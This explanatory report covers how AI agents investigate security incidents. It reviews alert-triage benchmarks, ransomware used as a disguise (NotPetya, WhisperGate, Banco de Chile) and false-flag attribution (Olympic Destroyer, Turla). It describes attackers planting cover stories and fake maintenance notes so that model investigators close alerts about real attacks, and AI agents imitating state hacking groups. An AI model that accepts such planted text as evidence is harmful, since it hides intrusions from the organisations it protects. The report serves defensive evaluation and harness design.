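Investigators also need to know how often a model mistakes ordinary work for an attack. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, November 2026) tests this by simulating a company and hiding an attack among its employees' activity. The simulated employees log in, send email, open files and use cloud services according to their roles and working hours.

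The simulator deliberately adds four kinds of innocent activity that resemble attacks:

- late-night sessions
- logins while traveling
- bulk file operations
- clusters of failed logins

Each look-alike has consistent details. A login by a travelling employee, for example, comes from an unfamiliar place, an unknown device and a plausible foreign address, as a login with a stolen password might. To tell them apart, the agent has to consider who the employee is and what they normally do.

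A security expert wrote the 74 attack scenarios. Four of them take only minutes and involve a single action, 44 unfold over hours, and 26 are campaigns lasting several days. The agent starts with a short alert and very few details, often just an email address, and has to search the company's records for the rest.

Amouyal and colleagues tested five agent designs, all using GPT-5.5 and limited to 20 model calls per investigation:

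- **Direct** lets the model alternate freely between reasoning and searching.
- **ReAct** makes it write down its reasoning before every search.
- **See–Plan–Act** separates planning from searching and lets the model revise its plan.
- **Reflexion** has a second model criticize the first draft, after which the agent investigates the gaps.
- **Multi-Agent** has a coordinator assign work to specialists in areas such as email and cloud services.

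Every scenario ran five times in a simulated healthcare company with more than 300 employees and about 600,000 recorded events. Half of the scenarios also ran in a second company with more than two million events.

The main scores concern indicators of compromise, here the internet addresses, domains, web links and email addresses connected with the attack. Recall, the share of the attack's indicators that the report included, ranged from 0.82 to 0.88. Precision, the share of listed indicators that belonged to the attack, ranged from 0.61 to 0.72, so roughly three or four of every ten indicators in a report were wrong. A company that blocked everything on the list would probably cut off some legitimate services.

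The agents did better at describing the attacks, reaching 91% to 96% of the conclusions that the scenario's author expected. An investigator could therefore receive a report with a largely correct account of the attack and an unreliable list of addresses.

Tripling the number of look-alikes had little effect. With the ReAct design in the healthcare company, recall fell from 0.88 to 0.87 and precision from 0.69 to 0.67. Tripling all employee activity, rather than just the look-alikes, lowered recall to 0.86 and precision to 0.65. Amouyal and colleagues conclude that added noise doesn't significantly affect performance.

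That conclusion may be too broad. The simulator allows at most three look-alikes per employee in a given period, and the precision score counts only addresses, domains and links. If an agent wrongly accused an employee of a suspicious bulk download but listed none of these, the score would not change. Every scenario also contains a real attack, so the test can't measure how often an agent would report an attack when none had happened.

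The choice of model mattered more for precision, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.85 in a smaller comparison of four other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest precision, in the Multi-Agent design, but reached only 37% of the expected conclusions there. A model can therefore score well on precision by listing a few correct indicators, even if it investigates poorly.

The hardest cases included insiders who stole data with their own accounts. The agents reached 52% to 72% of the expected conclusions when an employee downloaded large amounts of data before resigning, and 57% to 83% when an employee stole program code. No single action in these cases was forbidden, so they are the part of LEGION most similar to an attack by an intruder who uses a stolen account and the system's own tools.

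All the researchers work for Legion Security, a security vendor, which gives them a commercial interest in how people judge such agents. They have released the code and scenarios, so others can repeat the tests. They write that agents fail differently from people, but their comparison with human investigators is still under way.

LEGION's look-alikes can lead an agent to raise a false alarm, whereas a planted excuse is meant to make it miss an attack. An agent that scores well on the first problem may not score well on the second. If it readily accepts travel as the reason for a foreign login, it will raise fewer false alarms, but it may accept the same reason from an intruder who has read the employee's calendar.

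### Errors in both directions

The audit-log benchmark by Anand and colleagues, published in June 2026, shows how differently models balance the two errors. The researchers staged 25 of its 51 scenarios on Windows and Linux machines and took the other 26 from a public collection made for DARPA, the US defense research agency.

One task was to decide whether an alert came from a real attack. Anand and colleagues split long logs into pieces and counted an attack as caught if the model flagged any piece of its log. The table combines the results from both sets of scenarios.

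| Model | Attacks caught, of 10 | Harmless pieces flagged, of 166 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 133 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 134 |

The two Gemini models caught every attack, but they also flagged about 80% of the harmless pieces, so an investigator could learn little from their alarms. GPT-5 mini raised the fewest false alarms but missed three attacks. All five models are now old, and ten attacks are too few for a precise ranking.

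A model's tendency can also change with the task. When the models had to find an intruder moving from one machine to another, GPT-5 found only 2 of 24 movements and raised 3 false alarms, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found 11 and raised 45. This task is especially relevant to living off the land, because administrators also routinely connect to other machines.

The false alarms also suggest why masquerading might work on models. Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models had raised. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the name of a harmless scheduled task, "clear_logs", as the most damning evidence.

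A model that judges harmless activity hostile because of an alarming name may also miss an attack that uses dull names. The benchmark can't confirm this, because it didn't include attacks designed to evade models. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) also tested models on 135 real and false alerts in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, but assumed that the evidence was intact. A harness could test for this weakness by giving the model the same records twice, the second time with neutral labels in place of the names. If the verdict changes, it depended on the names, which an intruder could choose.

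Anand and colleagues also tested a second version of the prompt, which described attackers' behavior more precisely and listed common causes of false alarms. With the new prompt, GPT-5 mini's F1 score for finding ways an intruder had kept access rose from 0.12 to 0.58, mostly because the model raised fewer false alarms. For sorting alerts, Llama 4 Maverick's score rose from 0.17 to 0.45, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. An organization therefore has to test a prompt with the model it will use.

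A list of harmless causes could also help an intruder hide, a risk the benchmark didn't measure. The second prompt told models looking for data theft to ignore certain system-generated and temporary files. That was correct for the test scenarios, but an intruder who knew about such a rule could make stolen data look like a temporary file.

The models rated each event as low, medium or high suspicion, and only "high" counted as an alarm. When Anand and colleagues also counted "medium", most models raised more false alarms, often without catching more attacks. GPT-5, however, did better on nearly all tasks that used unprocessed logs.

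*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* had four models investigate one attack and one innocent period 100 times each, using the prepared queries and repeated rounds described earlier. GPT-5-mini always called the attack malicious but never decided about the innocent period, calling it uncertain in all 100 runs. It asked for a second round of evidence in 98 of those runs, but the extra evidence never led it to a benign verdict.

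| Model | Attack: malicious / benign / uncertain | Innocent period: malicious / benign / uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 / 0 / 6 | 1 / 89 / 10 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 / 3 / 2 | 1 / 85 / 14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 / 4 / 15 | 0 / 52 / 48 |

GPT-5-mini made no wrong accusation and missed nothing, but people would have had to review every innocent case. Closing its "uncertain" cases automatically would be dangerous, even though all of them were innocent in this test, because an intruder who planted evidence would then only need to get an "uncertain" verdict. All 100 runs also concerned the same obvious attack, with 286 failed logins on one account, so they provide little evidence about quieter intrusions.

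Without the investigation steps, no model classified the attack as malicious in any run. GPT-5-mini returned an uncertain verdict every time. Gemma classified both the attack and the innocent period as benign every time, so its perfect score on innocent activity doesn't show that it could tell the two apart.

Even the way a model reviews its own work can push it toward raising alarms or toward dismissing alerts. In the alert experiment by Tsegai and colleagues, one form of self-review changed 73 dismissals into alarms, and false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Another form changed 79 alarms into dismissals, and attacks caught fell from 121 to 67. Both used GPT-4.1 on the same alerts.

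### Requiring evidence of innocence

Most of the agents that Tsegai and colleagues studied found less evidence before dismissing an alert than before raising an alarm. ReAct's searches, for example, returned records an average of 0.92 times before a dismissal and 1.24 times before an alarm. Dismissing an alert should take more evidence, because a person will probably check an alarm but may never see a dismissed alert.

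The researchers' own design missed far fewer attacks. Its judge could dismiss an alert only if it had positive evidence of innocence, or if the investigation was complete enough to justify closing it. Finding no sign of an attack after one or two searches was not enough. The design also included other changes, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from this rule.

A planted maintenance note could satisfy such a rule because it looks like positive evidence of innocence, so the harness should also require the evidence to come from an independent source. In the ntdsutil example, the harness would reject the note on the server but accept an approval for that work from a ticket system the intruder could not reach.

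Canale tested a different safeguard, which limits the alerts a model may close. In a simulated company, language models removed 90% of the false alarms they saw, but they also closed every alert about 31% to 44% of the attacks, leaving none for an analyst. They closed all the alerts for even more attacks when the attacker put cover stories in text it controlled. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, one small model wrongly closed 43% to 86% of alerts from unfamiliar types of attack, up from 36%.

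Canale first let the model close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and the alert's calculated risk was below 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This recovered about a third of the erased attacks. An attacker who adapted the cover story could still succeed, because requiring high confidence gives little protection against a story that makes the model confident.

The stronger version sent every alert with a risk of 0.9 or more straight to analysts, bypassing the model, so 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The model, Gemini 4, decided the remaining 25 and erased none. An attacker who adapted cover stories for seven of these attacks also failed every time, but with so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in three. In three new simulated companies, the model erased four attacks.

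The complete system still found only 61% of attacks in the first three companies, and 17% of attacks of types that Canale had not used to tune it. Limiting the model's authority prevents a cover story from getting the most serious alerts closed, but it can't help when the activity looks so routine that no rule raises an alert.

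## Testing what the attack appears to be for

Some intruders make an attack obvious but disguise its purpose. A destructive program may display a ransom demand, a noisy attack on thousands of computers may distract from a quiet theft on one, and a spy may pose as an extortionist.

Responders plan their work around the first label they give an attack. If they call it ransomware, they will probably isolate the encrypted machines, restore them from backup and discuss whether to pay. They may never examine the machines that still work, even if the intruder left a remote-access program on one of them. Restoring a machine also destroys evidence unless someone copies the disk first.

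### NotPetya

NotPetya began spreading on 27 June 2017, partly through a hijacked update to Ukrainian tax software. According to International Business Times, victims saw a message saying that their files were encrypted and that "nobody can recover your files without our decryption service." The screen also showed an installation ID for victims to send to the attackers after paying.

It took one day to correct the view that NotPetya was ransomware. *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware* (Suiche, 2017) compared it with Petya, the 2016 ransomware it was based on. Petya kept a recoverable copy of the parts of the disk it replaced. NotPetya kept the first sector but overwrote the next 18, about 9 KB, without saving them. Most computers store nothing important there, so this was better evidence that the attackers didn't care about recovery than that the overwriting did serious damage.

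A few hours later, Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* added a stronger argument. In similar earlier ransomware, the installation ID contained the information attackers needed to recover the key. NotPetya's ID was random data, so Kaspersky concluded that the attackers could not decrypt a disk even if the victim paid. A commenter objected that a random ID could still serve as a reference number if the attackers had a table of IDs and keys. The attackers would have needed to receive each key somehow, so an investigator could look for that connection in network sensor records.

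Later events complicated both analyses. NotPetya encrypted individual files while Windows was running, then encrypted the disk's master file table and the beginning of each file after a restart. The random ID on the screen could not help undo the disk encryption, but a text file on the disk contained a real key for the individual files.

About a week after the outbreak, people who held NotPetya's private key decrypted a test file for Motherboard. The file was only about 200 KB, and researchers said bugs might make files over 1 MB impossible to decrypt. The key holders did not respond to a second file.

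Analysts also found a way to recover files without the disk key. NotPetya reused the same encryption data so often that they could reconstruct much of it from files whose contents they already knew. CrowdStrike's *Full Decryption of Systems Encrypted by Petya/NotPetya* reports that this method recovered 995 of 1,000 test files, and almost all the encrypted files on most of the real disks CrowdStrike examined.

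Investigators could therefore soundly conclude early on that paying would not restore the disk, but not that the data was gone. Neither finding establishes what the attackers wanted. In *48 hours after initial reports, many mysteries remain*, Grooten (2017) warned that the missing key could be a programming mistake. He recalled that some researchers were so eager to show that a set of leaked attack tools worked on fully updated Windows machines that they didn't notice their own machines lacked a recent update.

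### WhisperGate

WhisperGate first appeared on computers in Ukraine on 13 January 2022. Its note said that the hard drive was corrupted and demanded $10,000 in bitcoin. Victims were to send their organization's name through Tox, an encrypted messaging system.

The malware overwrote the master boot record, which tells a computer how to load its operating system, and had no way to restore it. Another program replaced the contents of files with one repeated byte, so no decryption key could recover them.

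Microsoft's *Destructive malware targeting Ukrainian organizations* (2022) corrected the ransomware label on 15 January, two days after the malware appeared. It pointed to the missing recovery mechanism and compared the attack with how criminal gangs usually operate.

| Usual criminal ransomware | WhisperGate |
|---|---|
| Customized for each victim | The same program at several victims |
| Encrypts the contents of files | Overwrote the boot record |
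| Rarely states the price and payment address in the note | Stated both |
| Offers a website or several ways to make contact | Offered only a Tox ID |
| Gives each victim an ID that matches a key | Gave no ID |

Microsoft concluded that the malware was designed to destroy, but said it could not assess the intent behind the attacks. Cisco Talos reports that a Ukrainian agency suspected the attackers of imitating a pro-Ukrainian group, which is a separate question from motive.

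### When a noisy attack covers a quiet one

Attackers can also use two programs, one to draw attention and one to do the real damage. On 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers hit organizations in Ukraine with HermeticWiper, which destroys data, and HermeticRansom, which encrypts files and leaves a ransom note.

HermeticRansom would have passed some of the checks that exposed WhisperGate. It really encrypted files, and Kaspersky's *Elections GoRansom* reports that its ransom note contained a victim ID and contact email addresses. CrowdStrike's *Decryptable PartyTicket Ransomware Reportedly Targeting Ukrainian Entities*, which calls the program PartyTicket, explains that a coding error made it generate the same key every time. Victims could therefore recover their files without paying, and CrowdStrike published a script to decrypt them. An investigator who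 stopped at these findings could have concluded that the attack was clumsy ransomware and missed the wiper.

ESET, a security company, thinks the attackers may have used the ransomware HermeticRansom to hide the actions of the wiper, HermeticWiper. The wiper also overwrote its own file with random data, probably to prevent analysis. Security Affairs quotes Symantec's finding that the attackers had used scheduled tasks to launch both programs. Tracing how the ransomware started could therefore have led an investigator to the wiper.

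HermeticRansom may not have been a decoy. Recorded Future's *HermeticWiper and PartyTicket Targeting Computers in Ukraine* concludes that the wiper and the ransomware both served to destroy data, and Kaspersky suggests that the attackers may have added the ransomware at the last minute to increase the damage. If they meant it as a distraction, it didn't work for long, because ESET and Symantec reported the wiper the same day.

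The diversion at Banco de Chile was more successful. On 24 May 2018, malware disabled computers at the bank, and the bank disconnected 9,000 branch machines to protect customers' accounts. Iturrieta and Sherwood (2018) report that the hackers meanwhile sent fraudulent transfers through SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international payments. The bank noticed and canceled some transactions, but lost about $10 million. Fundación Jaime Guzmán (2018), a Chilean foundation, counts four successful transfers, each to a different account in Hong Kong.

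The bank's account of the incident changed several times. *智利銀行SWIFT系統遭駭,近千萬美元失竊*, by TWCERT/CC, Taiwan's computer emergency response team, describes two statements by the bank, one on 24 May about a fault in its branches and one on 28 May confirming a virus. The bank's general manager, Eduardo Ebensperger, told reporters that the analysis had taken two or three days, according to The Standard CIO (2018). The bank reported the theft to the Hong Kong police on 31 May, and Ebensperger publicly called the virus a distraction on 9 June.

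Trend Micro analyzed a wiper that may have come from an attack on a Latin American bank that month. The company did not name the bank, but Security Affairs' *Crooks used a KilllDisk wiper in an attack against Banco de Chile* identifies Banco de Chile as the likely victim. Some people had first suspected ransomware, but the error message on the broken machines pointed to a wiper, and the sample contained no ransomware functions. Correctly identifying the malware would still not have revealed the theft, because the evidence of the transfers was in the payment system.

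### Spies posing as a ransomware gang

State groups have continued to use ransomware as cover. Recorded Future's *Ransomware as a State-Sponsored Weapon* lists several cases linked to China, including one in July 2025 in which a group used Warlock ransomware, possibly to steal sensitive information.

Rapid7's *Muddying the Tracks* (2026) describes an intrusion from early 2026. The intruders contacted employees through Microsoft Teams, persuaded them to share their screens, and had them type passwords into text files and add the intruders' devices to their login protection. The intruders then logged in to internal systems, including a domain controller, installed the remote-access tools DWAgent and AnyDesk, and copied data out.

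Employees then received emails claiming that Chaos, a criminal ransomware group, had stolen the company's data. One email directed them to a note on their desktops with login details for a private chat. Rapid7 searched every machine and found no such note. It also found no encrypted files, although Chaos normally encrypts data after stealing it. But the theft was real, and the intruders later published company data on the Chaos leak site.

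Rapid7 concluded with moderate confidence that the intruders were MuddyWater, a group affiliated with Iran's intelligence ministry, and that money was probably not their main goal. The evidence for the motive is weaker than the word "masquerade" suggests, because criminals also steal data, use remote-access tools and sometimes skip encryption. If the intruders were not MuddyWater, the case for espionage would lose most of its support. The intruders could also have wanted both intelligence and money.

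The company needed to remove the remote-access tools whichever motive the attackers had. Rapid7 warns that negotiating over a ransom can delay the discovery of these tools, and researchers similarly told Cybersecurity Dive that defenders may at first treat such an attack as financially motivated.

A case from September 2026 had the opposite disguise. IntelFusions' *Fake APT36 ransomware locks screens but encrypts nothing* (2026) describes malware that displayed a Pakistani flag, the name of a state-linked hacking group and a ransom note with no way to pay. K7 Labs investigated and found no encryption. Over the previous days, the attack had installed a cryptocurrency miner and two remote-access tools on the machine, with 12 to 24 hours between stages. Deleting only the fake ransomware would have left all three in place.

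### Five tests of the apparent motive

An investigator should first ask whether a key could restore the files. The ransom note may claim that one can, but a specialist can check by running the malware on an isolated machine and seeing what it does to data. If the malware has erased itself, the investigator may need a sample from another victim. If it overwrites files without keeping a copy, paying the ransom can't recover them, though the attacker may still be a criminal who intended them to be recoverable and made a mistake. Even when a key could work, the attacker may also have used a second program that destroys data.

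The next test is **whether the payment contact works**, and if not, why. NotPetya's contact address stopped working on the day of the outbreak. TechSpot counted 29 payments totaling $7,497 by then. The email provider, Posteo, had blocked the address, so a dead address doesn't prove that the attackers never intended to answer. A missing victim ID, as in WhisperGate, is more informative because the attackers would struggle to match a payment to a key. If the organization contacts the attackers, a decrypted test file is better evidence than a reply, though it proves only that they can decrypt that file.

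The investigator should then check **whether data was copied out earlier**, using network records from well before the ransom note appeared. Data theft alone doesn't distinguish spies from criminals, since many gangs steal data to put more pressure on victims to pay. But an extortionist has little reason to keep quiet about the theft. WhisperGate's note didn't mention stolen data, yet the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Charged for Conspiring with Russian Military Intelligence* describes an indictment alleging that the attackers took sensitive data, including health records, and offered it for sale the day they launched the malware.

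Investigators also need to know **which other systems changed in the same hours**. They should look for new accounts, remote-access tools, changes to backups and unusual payments, starting with systems that seem unaffected. Although this is the fourth check, someone should start it immediately, because a bank may still be able to cancel a transfer. If the intruder controlled the bank's payment system, its records may be unreliable, so the bank should compare them with the receiving bank's. The K7 Labs case shows why the search should also cover the preceding days.

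The last and weakest test is to ask **who gains if people believe the apparent motive**. Suiche argued that the ransomware disguise let NotPetya's makers blame a mysterious criminal group for a state attack. That is plausible, but somebody gains from almost any explanation, and an investigator who already suspects a particular government can easily find a way it would benefit. Investigators can use this test to choose what to check next, but they should not label the attack based on it.

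### Why a ransom note might mislead a model

A model investigator may be especially likely to accept a staged ransom attack as real. The ransom note gives a motive in plain language and resembles the many ransom notes and incident reports in training data. It also provides a complete story for the report, in which criminals broke in, encrypted the files and asked for money, so the model may stop looking for a second attack.

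This is a hypothesis, but some results described earlier make it reasonable. In the audit-log benchmark, most of the shared false alarms depended heavily on names, and in *SecRespond* models struggled with intrusions that no alert had flagged. A model could also make the opposite mistake and call ordinary but badly written ransomware a disguised wiper, because it has probably read many accounts of NotPetya.

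Researchers could test this with four versions of the same staged attack.

| | A key can restore the files | No key can restore the files |
|---|---|---|
| Ransom note present | Ordinary ransomware | Pseudo-ransomware |
| No ransom note | Encryption without a demand | Undisguised wiper |

The model would receive the same logs and malware analysis tools in every case, and would have to state the motive or answer "undetermined". Suppose it named extortion as the motive in 80% of the pseudo-ransomware cases and 10% of the undisguised wiper cases. The ransom note would have raised the rate by 70 percentage points, although the damage was identical. The researchers should write new malware and new notes, because a model may recognize well-known ones from its training data.

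Researchers would need a separate test for diversion, in which they hide a small data theft on one server and run the theft alone, with a wiper, and with the same wiper plus a ransom note. If the model found the theft less often in both wiper versions, the extra activity probably distracted it. A further drop with the note would suggest that the model also searched less because the note gave it a ready-made explanation. The researchers should also record which servers the model examined.

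Until such tests are available, a harness can require separate entries for what happened to the data, what the attackers demanded, and what their motive was. The motive stays "undetermined" until the model cites evidence beyond the ransom note. An early report might then read, "The files on 40 machines are unreadable, and a note demands payment. We do not yet know whether a key exists. We have not yet checked the payment system."

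## Testing who the attack appears to come from

Attribution is the work of identifying an attacker. Investigators infer who was responsible from the program code, the servers behind the attack, and the intruders' habits (known as tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs), language, working hours and apparent goals. An intruder who wants another group to take the blame can plant false evidence, called a false flag, in any of these. Governments base sanctions and criminal charges on attribution, so a mistake can do damage well beyond the company that was attacked.

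### What each clue costs to fake

The table ranks the clues roughly from cheapest to most expensive to fake.

| Clue | What an intruder has to do to fake it | Innocent reason for a match |
|---|---|---|
| Language and names left in files | Type some foreign words or change a setting | The programmer reused somebody else's code |
| Working hours | Set a false clock, or keep another country's hours for months | Many countries share a time zone |
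| Apparent motive | Choose a victim or a date that suits another group | Several groups want the same information |
| Code and tools | Copy, buy or steal another group's program | Many groups use the same public tools |
| TTPs | Imitate another group's habits throughout an intrusion | Many groups have the same habits |
| Servers and web domains | Take over or share servers with a history of use by that group | Groups rent from the same companies |

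Motive is the hardest to place. An intruder can time an attack to fit a political quarrel but usually can't create the quarrel.

Files sometimes include a user name, a language setting or a folder path that the developer's computer added automatically. A post on the International Committee of the Red Cross blog (ICRC, 2019) describes these details as good evidence if the attackers overlooked them, but they are also among the easiest to plant.

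Faking one clue is easy, but making a set of false clues consistent is much harder, so investigators look for a clue that doesn't fit the others.

### Olympic Destroyer's copied header

On 9 February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Within days, teams around the world had found features that pointed to groups in China, Russia and North Korea, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research center.

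Some of these clues were weak. The malware looked for a file called evtchk.txt. Malware from a bank theft in Bangladesh, which was attributed to a branch of North Korea's Lazarus group, had used a similar name, evtchk.bat. Cisco Talos considered the resemblance a clue, but far from proof. Two other components shared code with known malware only because their makers had all used Mimikatz, a public password-stealing tool.

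The component that erased files contained a much stronger clue. Microsoft's development tools add a list, known as the Rich header, of the compilers and libraries used to build a Windows program. Securelist, the research blog of the security company Kaspersky, reported that this component had exactly the same Rich header as a Lazarus program. That would normally mean that somebody had built both programs with the same setup.

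However, the header didn't match the program.

| | What the header listed | What the program contained |
|---|---|---|
| Development tool | Visual Studio 6, from 1998 | Startup code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces |
| Windows libraries | Parts consistent with Visual Studio 6 | References to a library that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out |

The researchers built an almost identical program with Visual Studio 2010 and got a completely different header. They concluded that the attackers had copied their header from a Lazarus program.

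They also found another version of the malware, which somebody in France had uploaded to a scanning service on the day of the attack. This one had a genuine header and no longer waited 60 minutes before shutting down the computer. Its compile time was 10:42, less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang. If that time is true, the attackers probably built this version in a hurry and forgot to forge the header.

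Kaspersky gave two accounts of how it reached its conclusion. Securelist wrote that the match, found on 13 February, had felt like a false flag from the beginning. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* reports that the researchers first suspected Lazarus, then rechecked the header because the motive and other details at an affected site didn't fit. The company announced the forgery on 8 March, according to Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* (2018).

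Exposing the copied header removed the best evidence against Lazarus but didn't identify the forger. Kaspersky left that question open, but noted that the attackers had used a privacy service and a hosting company that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group also known as APT28, had used before. Other customers could also use both services.

In October 2020, the United States charged six officers of Unit 74455, the Russian military intelligence unit that researchers call Sandworm. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* lists two of them as having developed components of both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya. The charges are accusations, not court findings. If they are true, the clues that resembled APT28 pointed to the right intelligence service but the wrong unit.

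SecureWorld quotes the department's view that the attempt to blame North Korea failed. It failed because specialists reverse-engineered the malware. A model given only "header identical to a Lazarus sample" would have had little reason to doubt it. An ordinary program can check whether a header is consistent with the code, and the harness should give the model that result whenever it reports a header match.

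### Turla and the Iranian tools

The Olympic Destroyer forgery contained a contradiction that investigators could find, but an intruder who steals another group's tools and servers doesn't need to forge anything.

Turla is a hacking group widely linked to Russia. In a joint advisory, the US and British agencies NSA and NCSC (2019) reported that Turla had been using two hacking tools, Neuron and Nautilus, that were very likely Iranian. The Iranian hackers almost certainly didn't know Turla was using their tools. Citing the security company Symantec, CISA's *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019) identifies the Iranian group as APT34, or OilRig.

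Turla broke into an Iranian group's systems. It copied files and recorded keystrokes, which gave it lists of current victims, passwords for the group's servers, and the code needed to build tools such as Neuron. It also used Iranian control servers to send its own malware to victims.

An investigator examining one of these victims could have found a real Iranian program that received its commands from a real Iranian server. Every check on the program and the server would have supported the wrong conclusion that the attackers were Iranian.

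The agencies found the real operator by comparing many victims and studying who had connected to each one. In some cases, a tool had been installed from an address linked to Iranian hackers and later taken over from a server linked to Turla. In others, Turla already had access through its own malware, Snake, and then added Neuron.

Turla had also searched for Iranian back doors in at least 35 countries. A log recovered from one victim covered more than 3,500 addresses. The agencies inferred from this search that Turla knew a lot about the tools but did not know where all of them were.

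An investigator could also have mistaken the Iranian group for Turla. The NCSC published advisories about Turla's use of Neuron and Nautilus in 2017 and 2018, before analysts had worked out that the tools were Iranian. Someone who relied on those advisories could have found Neuron on a computer and concluded that Turla had broken in.

Computer Weekly reports that the 2019 advisory came out of a two-year investigation. Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure in Widespread Attacks* reports that this was believed to be the first publicly known case of one state-backed group taking over a rival's attack servers.

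A harness can prevent part of this error by having the model answer three questions separately: who wrote the tool, who normally controls the server, and who was operating both during this intrusion. The model shouldn't assume that evidence for one answer also supports the others.

### One model playing five groups

Servers can therefore mislead an investigator even though they are hard to fake. TTPs rank almost as high in the table because an imitator has to copy them throughout an intrusion. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) argues that AI agents have removed this difficulty and that attribution by TTPs is collapsing.

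Claude Opus 4.6 played five groups: APT28, APT29, APT41, APT44 (another name for Sandworm) and Lazarus. Each agent's prompt was based on its group's page in MITRE ATT&CK. The agents attacked two test networks, one modelled on a company and one on a military exercise. Opus 4.6 also defended the network in half of the runs, and a smaller model, alias2-mini, did so in the other half. There were 20 runs, one for each combination of group, network and defending model.

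The agents broke into the company network in all ten runs and took over between 2 and 12 machines. They made almost no progress in the military network, which was divided into separate zones.

Balassone and colleagues then calculated precision, the share of an agent's techniques that appear in the real group's profile. The table combines the two company runs for each group.

| Group imitated | Techniques used | Also in the group's profile | Precision |
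|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% |

The paper concludes that analysts could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups. But no analyst or attribution system examined the attacks, so the experiment didn't test whether the imitation would deceive anyone.

High precision is also easier to reach than it sounds, because the profiles overlap. More than half of the techniques the paper's appendix lists for APT29 also appear in its list for APT28. Both lists include trying common passwords on many accounts, running commands in PowerShell and copying the network's password database.

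In the APT28 imitation, 32 of the 45 techniques match APT28's profile, a precision of 71%. If 30 of the 45 also matched APT29's profile (a hypothetical figure), the precision for APT29 would be 67%, and the techniques would barely favor one group over the other. Balassone and colleagues didn't publish how well the techniques match groups other than the one being imitated, and without that comparison we can't tell much from the 71% about who an analyst would blame.

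Even behavior that the paper presents as distinctive of one group appeared in other groups' runs. The paper associates APT28 with pass-the-hash, which means logging in with a scrambled password without unscrambling it, but the Lazarus agent also did this. It associates APT29 with DCSync, which tricks a domain controller into sending out password data, but an APT44 agent also used it. It associates APT41 with capturing passwords at the login prompt, but an APT28 agent did this too.

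The agents also left out much of what makes the real groups recognizable. They used only 4% to 34% of the relevant techniques in the profiles, depending on the run, and none used custom malware or anti-forensics. Balassone and colleagues write that the agents' traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles" and are too generic to tell one group from another. Their results are better evidence of this problem than of successful impersonation.

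In all 20 runs, the agents began by scanning the network, looking for services and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten company runs, they took over Velociraptor, a security tool the defenders used to manage their machines. No group's profile includes this behavior. Even before attackers had AI agents, shared tools made it harder for investigators to learn who was behind an intrusion from its early part. If real attackers adopt the same models and tools, investigators will learn even less from it.

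There are also reasons to doubt the scoring. The model that carried out the attacks also produced the first list of techniques from the logs, and a person then checked it. Most of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software and one of the defending models, and another author works for CYBER RANGES, which provided the networks, but the paper declares no competing interests.

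A fair test would mix records of real intrusions with imitations, remove the names, and ask analysts and attribution systems to name the group responsible or answer "unknown". If the analysts and systems blamed the imitated group much more often than the other four, the agents would have learned to impersonate it. Until someone runs such a test, investigators should give less weight to techniques that appear in many profiles, but they needn't abandon tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) as evidence.

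### How well models attribute attacks

Models are better at connecting a clue to a known group than at recognizing that somebody planted it. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested eight general models and seven security models on questions drawn from existing benchmarks and threat reports.

| Task | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 |
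|---|---|---|---|
| Linking activity to a known group (accuracy) | 89% | 65% | 82% |
| Attributing a campaign (accuracy) | 71% | 67% | 65% |
| Detecting a false flag (F1) | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The security models scored between 0.29 and 0.58 on false flags, so specialization didn't help. Even GPT-5's score of 0.68 may be less impressive than it looks, because a model that always answered "false flag" would score 0.67 on a yes-or-no test in which half the cases were false flags.

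In one example, a security agent saw suspicious traffic on a bank's network and blamed the malware QakBot because the indicators looked similar, although the servers belonged to IcedID, a different malware family. In another, it linked one incident to two groups because its sources disagreed. Indicators that attackers had deliberately reused caused few of the failures, affecting 2.8% of cases for general models and 0.9% for agents. Such reuse may have been rare in the test data, so these low rates don't mean it is harmless.

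*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested an easier skill with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2. The models read 350 published reports, about 3,000 words long on average, and extracted facts such as the name of the group responsible. They got the name right 87% to 89% of the time. Some errors occurred because a report about one group often mentions others that have used similar methods.

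When the models instead received a group's name and description, they named the correct country only 70% to 78% of the time. Adding examples to the prompt often made the results worse.

The study by Mezzi and colleagues doesn't fully support the claim Balassone and colleagues cite it for, that models attribute attacks inconsistently and with too much confidence. Mezzi and colleagues didn't ask the models to work out who was behind an attack from logs or malware. When they repeated each question ten times, the range for the average scores was at most 2 percentage points wide for extracting facts and 6 points for recalling them. Individual answers could still have changed even though the averages barely did.

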